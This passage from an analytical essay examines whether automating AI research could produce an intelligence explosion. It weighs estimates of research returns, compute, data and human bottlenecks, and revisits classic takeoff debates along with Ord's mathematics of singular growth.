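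The vision estimate has a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so even that one doesn't exclude a fading loop. Forethought gives it the most weight because the field is closest to modern AI, and then adjusts it upwards. Training methods, post-training and faster ways of running models multiply each other's benefits, which might double r. New abilities that efficiency figures leave out might double it again. Forethought's best guess is therefore about 1 to 4. It lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed, because past researchers had ever more chips to experiment with. These adjustments are judgement calls, and each is larger than the distance between the measured values and 1.

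Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values of r fell between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold. The other two intervals extend well below it, one to 0.38.

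Ho and Whitfill acknowledge how weak this evidence is. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to computer vision research. The measure of progress is also a single average rate for each field rather than a series of observations, so the method relies on assumptions about the shape of the curve.

They therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI data from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. About two thirds of research spending went on compute, so total research input grew roughly 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency for language models grew about threefold a year, which puts r just below 1. This method has the opposite flaw, because it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Academic staff and compute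 have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth rate of research input and raise r.

A harder problem is that compute grew quickly throughout the period. If the software gains depended on the extra chips, the estimates of r are too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Under a simple assumption about how labour and compute combine, Ho and Whitfill would cut every estimate to a third of its value, which puts all of them below 1. But it is unclear how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports different results from two versions of its model.

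Other errors push the estimates down. Most of the estimates cover pretraining and leave out gains from post-training and better shells. Chan and colleagues also suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, in which case a more capable model would be worth more than the equation allows. Ho and Whitfill think this could move r either way, since the returns to intelligence in research could be very high, but intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

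The software estimates are still several times higher than the estimate for the whole economy, so declining research productivity elsewhere is not a good reason to dismiss the loop. The software figures are good evidence that AI software has improved at least about as fast as the effort behind it while compute was growing. It is much less certain whether r would stay above 1 if compute were held fixed, and the data don't support a confident answer either way.

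### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to project how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's exponents across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Efficiency has to double about 8.5 times, a roughly 360-fold improvement, for the growth rate to become ten times higher. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the present pace, which puts the total at about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

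The projection assumes that AI does all of the research from the first day, that r stays constant, and that nothing else slows the loop. Less obviously, it also assumes that the exponents are right. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill describe such values as unrealistic, but they hope the ratio r is about right even if the two exponents are not.

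Even if that hope is reasonable, the timing remains uncertain. The ratio determines whether the loop speeds up, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. Past data reveal little about the difference because, as Erdil and colleagues explain, many pairs of exponents with the same ratio fit equally well when effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates.

Suppose r is about 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' work, but λ is 0.6, as in the worked example. Reaching the tenfold pace then takes about three years instead of a year and a half, and requires about a millionfold improvement in efficiency. The economic model *GATE* (2025) summarises the work of Erdil and colleagues as an r of about 1.25 for software, and combines it with a λ of 0.4 to get a β of 0.32. Each doubling would then take only 5 percent less time than the last. Reaching the tenfold pace would take more than six years and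 require a trillionfold improvement, and the software would very likely run into some limit long before then. An r above 1 can therefore produce either an explosion or an acceleration that hardly anyone would notice for years.

The result also depends on the starting pace. If efficiency triples each year, as older estimates suggest, the first doubling takes about seven and a half months and the 17 months become 29. Chan and colleagues, however, start from today's pace, although full automation would add a very large number of researchers at once. Forethought roughly guesses that this alone would cut the doubling time to a month or two. The year and a half is best read as an illustration of what r > 1 can do, and the actual time could be longer by several years or more.

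### The condition while people still do part of the work

All of this concerns a future in which AI does the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies today, when AI does only some of it. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to R&D × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and the added effort makes algorithms more efficient. The product of the factors is the percentage gain in efficiency that a 1 percent gain produces after one pass through this loop. If the product is greater than 1, the next gain is larger still. The return to R&D is again r, but research effort now covers people, AI and experimental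 compute together. In the fully automated model, 1 percent more efficiency means 1 percent more research effort, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the return to R&D at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in training compute, and they use past models to see how the score rises with compute. From this they estimate the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score.

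The remaining factor is how much each point raises research effort. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure seems to have been lower than 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift in a survey. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, whereas 15 percent per point would have produced a more than ninefold rise.

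Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it describes only people's own tasks, which are one part of research. Both considerations put the true figure below 9 percent. But the threshold could also be lower, because it assumes a return to R&D of 1. If the return were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would be 8 percent per point, and 9 percent would exceed it. The finding that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration is therefore plausible, but a different published value for one input would reverse it.

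### Why the figure is probably rising

The 9 percent is an average over more than a year of model releases, and the early releases probably contributed less than the late ones. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were of no use to researchers. As a hypothetical example, if uplift had reached only 1.5-fold after the first ten of the 16 points and then climbed to fourfold over the last six, each of those six would have raised it by about 18 percent, which is above the threshold.

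They also have a structural reason to expect an increase. A better model can only speed up the research that AI takes part in, so each point speeds up research more as developers hand over more of the work. This handover is happening quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a formula. If AI labour substitutes for other inputs in a simple way, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of the R&D budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. They put that number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study. With their other figures, a developer would reach the threshold only if it spent at least half its R&D budget on running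 AI, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short.

This is a more demanding test than the survey suggests. By the same formula, the 9 percent already implies that AI labour takes up 29 to 58 percent of the budget, but Cunningham and colleagues believe the share is still low. Either the staff greatly overestimated their uplift, or a more capable model is now worth more than the 2023 study implies. The second is quite possible, because the models in that study could not carry out research tasks on their own.

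The loop can close through revenue as well as through software. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the software loop, so the two together could pass the threshold when neither does alone. The economic loops would be slower because they depend on building data centres.

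The condition also covers only the abilities that AI research uses. Models could improve faster at optimising algorithms while improving at their old pace in work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a method, such as a much better way of learning from few examples, that made it broad.

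More data could settle part of this. The largest gap is in data on the budget share. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on what developers spend on running AI for research, although every developer could calculate its own share from its accounts.

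## Limits from compute, data, time and tasks AI cannot do

Estimates of r describe how AI research has responded when staff, chips and data all grew together. Automation would multiply only the staff. If the other inputs don't grow, or if AI can do most but not all of the research, the new AI researchers may have to wait for chips, data or work that only humans can do.

### Chips for experiments

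Suppose a company's research staff grew 100-fold overnight while its stock of chips stayed the same. The effect on its research would depend on whether staff and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes to the extent that researchers can replace experiments with thinking, for instance by weeding out bad ideas before testing them. But to the extent that ideas are of little use until tested, staff and compute are complements, and most of the new staff would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

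Economists express this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows how much research effort rises when staff multiplies but compute stays fixed, for a company where the two start out equally important.

| σ | 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold | 330-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
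| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

Adding researchers always helps if σ is 1 or above, but if σ is below 1, there is a limit to how far they can raise research effort. At a σ of 0.5, for example, no number of added researchers can more than double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to staff. Here, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee that goes with a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute. They put it at 2.58, which would mean that a shortage of chips need not stop recursive self-improvement.

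They then tried a version in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its frontier models. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to hiring a researcher, even though compute got cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a million AI researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

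The two answers differ because only one assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. The data don't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the calculation is meant to show what happens when that number changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of R&D compute and final training runs 10 percent. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, σ wouldn't change, but the disagreement shows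 how poor the information is.

The more favourable estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolations from very small scales already work. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage only raises the ceiling. To remove the ceiling, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. They might, since this is a research skill like any other, but nobody has measured how fast this skill improves.

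### Training runs that stop growing

Small experiments are less informative if the best ideas pay off only in large models, and there is some evidence that they do. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed or replaced one innovation at a time in a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance.

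Most of the innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying their separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so their benefits partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test still brought the total gain to less than 100-fold.

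The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested. Extrapolating the trend for an early kind of Transformer to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which is less than the largest runs used, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and amount of training text, which developers adopted after 2022, adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. The switch to Transformers and this better balance make up 88 percent of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, counted in doublings. In Google DeepMind's report, Genewein and colleagues instead credit most of the progress to many small improvements.

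If algorithms have improved largely because training runs kept growing, a self-improvement loop with a fixed stock of chips would lose part of the progress that the estimates of r are based on. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters and the extrapolation is sensitive to the exact slope for LSTMs. Still, the extrapolation gives a 77-fold advantage for 2017, which is plausible compared with earlier estimates of 20-fold to 60-fold.

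That rough agreement also supports extrapolating from small experiments, because the Transformer's growing advantage was visible in models that are tiny by current standards. However, Gundlach and colleagues knew which design to test. They warn that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, and a company that screened its ideas in small experiments would discard those.

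In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs. They write an extreme version of the problem as C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. But they suggest that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their compute was growing. Those developers had little reason to look for ways to keep getting more out of a run of the same size, though academic groups with few chips do this to some extent. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods.

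This reply is reasonable, though there is little evidence about how much such a search would find. The reply is also stronger because a fixed supply of chips can still be large. A leading developer already has enough chips for enormous training runs, so a new design that excels at that scale would be useful immediately. The developer would lose only the further gains that past designs showed as runs grew.

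### Data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may not come from algorithms. It is usually measured as every improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, which includes gains from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer".

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for a large fraction of algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to datasets that are larger and much closer to the skills people test. Developers pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they build replicas of popular websites where agents can practise. Millidge sees this effort as a sign that the models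 still lack some core ability to learn, and doubts that covering human skills one at a time would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

Millidge argued from experience in the field, without detailed evidence, but proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combining published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At their largest compute budget, the newest data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

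The models were very small, though, and the scores came from ten fairly easy tests. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. Better recipes may matter more for large models, since much of their value comes from making large training runs work at all. The modest 3.7-fold gain from recipes is consistent with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that most changes to the model help little at small scale.

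A loop that depends on data could stall when good data runs out. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl, and filtering a fixed stock can yield only limited gains. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028.

However, much of the work on data is research that AI could do. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could train models on different datasets and see which does best. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gave a one-time boost, but they think post-training data is easier to expand, partly because AI systems could help design practice environments.

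Synthetic data can also ease the shortage wherever a program can check the answers, as it can in a fair amount of AI research. But Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on slow and noisy feedback from the real world. So a shortage of data may restrict what the resulting AI is good at more than it hinders the self-improvement loop.

### Work that stays with humans

If AI can do 90 hours of a 100-hour research project and works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 hours, a 5.3-fold speed-up. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes ten hours, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold as long as 10 percent of the work stays at human speed.

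If the human share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, however, the cap rises to 100-fold. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors, where advances in one can help research in another and higher output pays for more research. They conclude that these bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation in the other sectors led to a singularity (infinite output in the equations) within six years. That result relies partly on hardware and economic growth, so it doesn't show that software alone could produce an explosion within months.

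*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software research on its own, with human staff and chips fixed. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. In the model, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If only efficiency improves, humans become the bottleneck, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks while the AI workforce doesn't grow.

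To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still required humans. If 10 percent of all work required humans, that share would fall to 4 percent after one doubling and 1.6 percent after two.

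On the central figures, capability improves at 3.45 times the rate needed for acceleration, and efficiency at 1.07 times. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli cautions that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations do not account for shortages of compute for experiments or training.

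If this is right, tasks that AI can't yet do are a weaker obstacle than the tenfold cap suggests. The cap holds only if research needs every task in fixed proportions. In Tadepalli's main case, where more of one task can partly make up for less of another, research effort could grow about 370-fold with a human share of 10 percent and unlimited AI labour for the rest.

The estimate of how fast the human share shrinks is more doubtful, because it comes from 96 test tasks and assumes that only length makes a task hard. Deciding which line of research to abandon might take an experienced person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. As Chan and colleagues note, nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would delay the rest.

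### Waiting and coordination

A three-month training run delays the next round of improvement no matter how many researchers are waiting for it. More efficient training would let a developer reach the same ability with a shorter run, but developers have so far tended to use efficiency gains to build better models instead. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much long processes would slow the self-improvement loop.

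Some steps in research also have to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Jones's model partly accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, but it still allows research to go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

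Trammell adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", his term for the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's system for running teams of agents is one example, and an accurate simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once would be another. If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

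AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies need no training period and can share code and experiment logs immediately, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He also accepts that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent, without a larger team. But copies of the same model currently tend to share blind spots, which reduces the value of adding more.

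Hardly anyone has measured these limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and the experiment doesn't show whether crowding or a lack of ability caused the slowdown. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, which would show when additional agents stop helping.

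### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

These limits won't affect every ability equally. A developer could have an endless supply of programming problems but very little data on how to negotiate a contract. This imbalance is one possible cause of the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues expect, in which each gain in efficiency adds less than the last to the abilities that AI research doesn't use.

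The result could be major advances in mathematics and computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. Chan and colleagues think this gap would give society more time to respond. But they list cyber operations among the areas where AI might become superhuman early, and a developer with a large lead in that area could do serious damage even if its AI weren't good at everything.

AI's uneven abilities can also cut short an acceleration within AI research itself. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduced that part's compute to zero, efficiency would double and then stop rising until somebody improved the other part. Some parts also have an inherent limit. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a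 growth spurt, in which each advance speeds up the next for a while and then progress slows down.

They expect AI to help most with work that takes little compute to test, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where a proper test may need a large training run. This would weaken the explosion argument if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains in training efficiency came from one change of architecture.

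A temporary growth spurt would look much like the start of a lasting acceleration. Overall efficiency figures might not show which was happening, so Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording which kinds of algorithm AI is improving. A company whose gains came almost entirely from faster low-level code would have reason to expect a slowdown, whereas a series of better architectures would suggest that the loop had got past one of its most expensive bottlenecks.

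## How steep the acceleration could be, and what ends it

Even a temporary acceleration could take AI well past human ability if it were steep enough. When AI could not yet help much with research, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano all predicted how fast takeoff would be. Enough has happened since to check some of their predictions.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

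rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate at which intelligence grows is the first divided by the second. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on speed, treats this equation as true by definition, so any prediction comes from assumptions about how the two quantities change. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly.

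Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff was likely. Improving an AI might be easy around human level, because a new AI could quickly read the whole internet, run on much more hardware, or need only one last insight. The effort put into improving it would grow as investment increased, and would grow faster after what Bostrom calls the crossover, when most of the system's improvement starts to come from its own work. The window opens close to the crossover.

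The argument about low difficulty is much weaker now than when it was made. *Superintelligence 6* includes the objection that developers would use such easy gains long before AI reached human level, and they have. Pretraining already uses much of the internet's text and enormous numbers of chips.

The argument about rising effort has held up better, though more effort doesn't guarantee faster progress. *Superintelligence 6* cites renewable energy, where public research funding jumped around 1980 but the measures of progress hardly changed. The guide also uses Google to show how far a company can be from the crossover. If its employees spend half a percent of their working hours searching the web, a search engine that is 10 percent faster saves them only 0.05 percent of their time. AI developers are much closer to the crossover because their models write so much code.

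### One project against the world economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008), in *AI Go Foom*, disagreed about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Robin Hanson, an economist, thought the chance was small but still worth having someone work on.

Yudkowsky starts from the history of optimisation, his term for producing designs that would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Natural selection produced cats and human brains produced science, but cats did not change how natural selection works and science has not redesigned the brain. In each case, the process that made the improvements stayed nearly the same. An AI that rewrote itself would also change the process that was improving it. Yudkowsky compares this to a wheelbarrow that a labourer pushes at constant speed. If its speed depended instead on how far it had already gone, its progress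 would become exponential. He concluded that a self-improving AI would either get almost nowhere or, above some threshold, take off abruptly, which he called "FOOM".

Hanson argued from economic history that the arrival of humans, farming and industry each made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster, yet the places that went first did not take over the world. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution, and northern Europe gained more but needed a large economy around it to build things. Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern. He still expected fast growth, and Yudkowsky took his extrapolation to mean a world economy that doubled about every month. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view of industrialisation as a chain of inventions by various people, from gears to steam engines to railways,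 with no single moment when it happened.

Hanson replied that an AI with full power to rewrite itself might lack the wisdom to do it usefully. He also thought Yudkowsky's theory implied that writing and science caused the great accelerations of human history, whereas writing did little for early farming. Yudkowsky answered that his theory was about the quality of designs, which is hard to infer from growth figures. For instance, if a new kind of wolf hunts 20 percent better but needs 10 percent more energy, the same supply of prey may support fewer wolves. Both objections have merit, but Yudkowsky's also makes his own theory hard to test.

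The leading AI systems come from companies with thousands of staff and vast data centres, and they learned mostly from text that the rest of the world wrote. Yudkowsky had instead pictured the winner as "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with a few deep insights. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate, concludes that Hanson's incidental predictions did a little better than Yudkowsky's, and possibly much better, depending on which topics one counts. A commenter on the review adds that compute turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's models suggested.

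But these predictions concern the years before AI can do all of AI research, and the main dispute was about what happens afterwards. The Jones model has a threshold (an r of 1), as Yudkowsky argued, but crossing it need not have the dramatic effect he expected.

### A test based on world output

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse AI that already transforms the world. Despite the name, a slow takeoff in this sense means AI changes the world earlier, before anyone has superintelligence. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says most of the disagreement is about that earlier period.

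Christiano also proposed a test under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent in ordinary times. AI Impacts, a research project, compares this test with Bostrom's categories. A takeoff that lasted five years would be moderate in Bostrom's categories but could be slow by Christiano's test.

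Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expected world output to stay on trend, with no years of 30 percent growth, until an AI abruptly ended the world. He argued that an earlier system can contain 95 percent of the technology and still have almost none of the impact. For example, chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have no space programme, and AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go using mostly familiar techniques. He also thought institutions would keep early AI's effects from showing up in the economic figures. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes no practical difference if approval takes many months.

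Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example in the 2018 essay, arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful. Yudkowsky objected that this shows only that AI might develop differently and gives no reason to expect smooth progress.

So far, Christiano seems to have been right that imperfect AI would be useful. Models that cannot run a research project alone already do much of the programming at the companies that build them. World output has not sped up in the same way. Yudkowsky predicted this, but Christiano did not predict a speedup by now either. Yudkowsky's forecast is also hard to check, because growth would look ordinary until the very end if he were right.

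In April 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave 57 percent to the question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018). In October, forecasters gave only 43 percent to a simpler question from WilliamKiely (2020), *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* before 2050. Since a slow takeoff requires such a doubling, the two figures are consistent only if many people answered the first question assuming that explosive growth would come at some point.

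The test can also count a perfectly steady technological trend as a fast takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* considers an economy where AI can fully replace human labour and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. In the four years before that, if human output stays level, AI output grows from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent, and world output rises 1.98-fold, just short of the doubling needed to pass the test. If AI output grew tenfold a year, world output would rise by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

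World output is also a poor guide to the window, which depends on what happens inside one company. A developer could automate its own research and make several years' worth of progress before many customers had changed how they work.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

The older arguments give little detail about the shape of the curve. In the Jones model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Economists miss this because they write the equation with a power of A.

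He starts with a more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. Growth is faster than exponential if the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed level. It is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time, if the total time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is finite:

total time = ∫ dA / f(A)

If dA/dt = A · log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A grows faster than exponentially. But the integral is infinite, because the logarithm of A, which is roughly the number of digits in A, grows only exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year, A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second and to 100 million in the third. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many of these yearly doublings, so A never gets there.

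| Equation | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = A | Gains the same number of digits each year | No |
| dA/dt = A · log A | The number of digits multiplies by the same factor each year | No |
| dA/dt = A · (log A)² | The number of digits itself goes to infinity | Yes |
| dA/dt = A² | Each doubling takes half as long as the last | Yes |

Ord thinks A · log A could describe a real process. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from each other's work. Multiplying the number of researchers by their productivity gives A · log A. Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this form for much the same reason and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the equation covers only a narrow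 range of growth. Growth could easily fall outside that range if ideas became harder to find or researchers duplicated each other's work.

### Why each round has to get shorter

Such equations assume that every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, a developer has to finish a model before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore treats the loop as a series of rounds, each with its own generation time.

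If every round of improvement takes three months, capability can't become infinite by any given date, because only finitely many rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount. This holds even if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose the first round doubles capability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, capability has risen 32,768-fold, and the time per doubling has fallen from three months to about 11 days. If the pattern continued, that time would keep falling towards zero, but capability would remain finite. The same is true if rounds get shorter but can never take less than some minimum time, even a second.

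To reach infinity, a developer would have to complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. Growth is singular if and only if:

- the generation times add up to a finite total (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … converges), and
- the improvements add up to an infinite total (ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … diverges).

Ord illustrates this with an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, published in 1985. Computing speed has historically doubled about every two years. Suppose AIs take over the research that sustains this trend, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, while speed keeps doubling without limit, so both conditions hold and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

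Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that infinitely many rounds of improvement could fit into a finite time even if the computers didn't improve exponentially. Speed need only grow with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times faster than the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times faster. If speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, the tenth round takes a tenth as long as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as long, but the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit.

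Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and Ord gives two examples of the odd results this can produce. In the first, which is not singular, the rounds shorten as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, which is singular, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, even though the improvements shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on.

Yet the first process would be far more alarming to live through. If its first round takes a month and A starts at 1, then after four rounds, which take just over two months, A has 620 digits. The second process takes more than eight years to reach infinity, and one month before it gets there, A has risen by only about 460. So whether growth is singular has almost no bearing on how dangerous the next year would be.

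### Speed limits and ceilings

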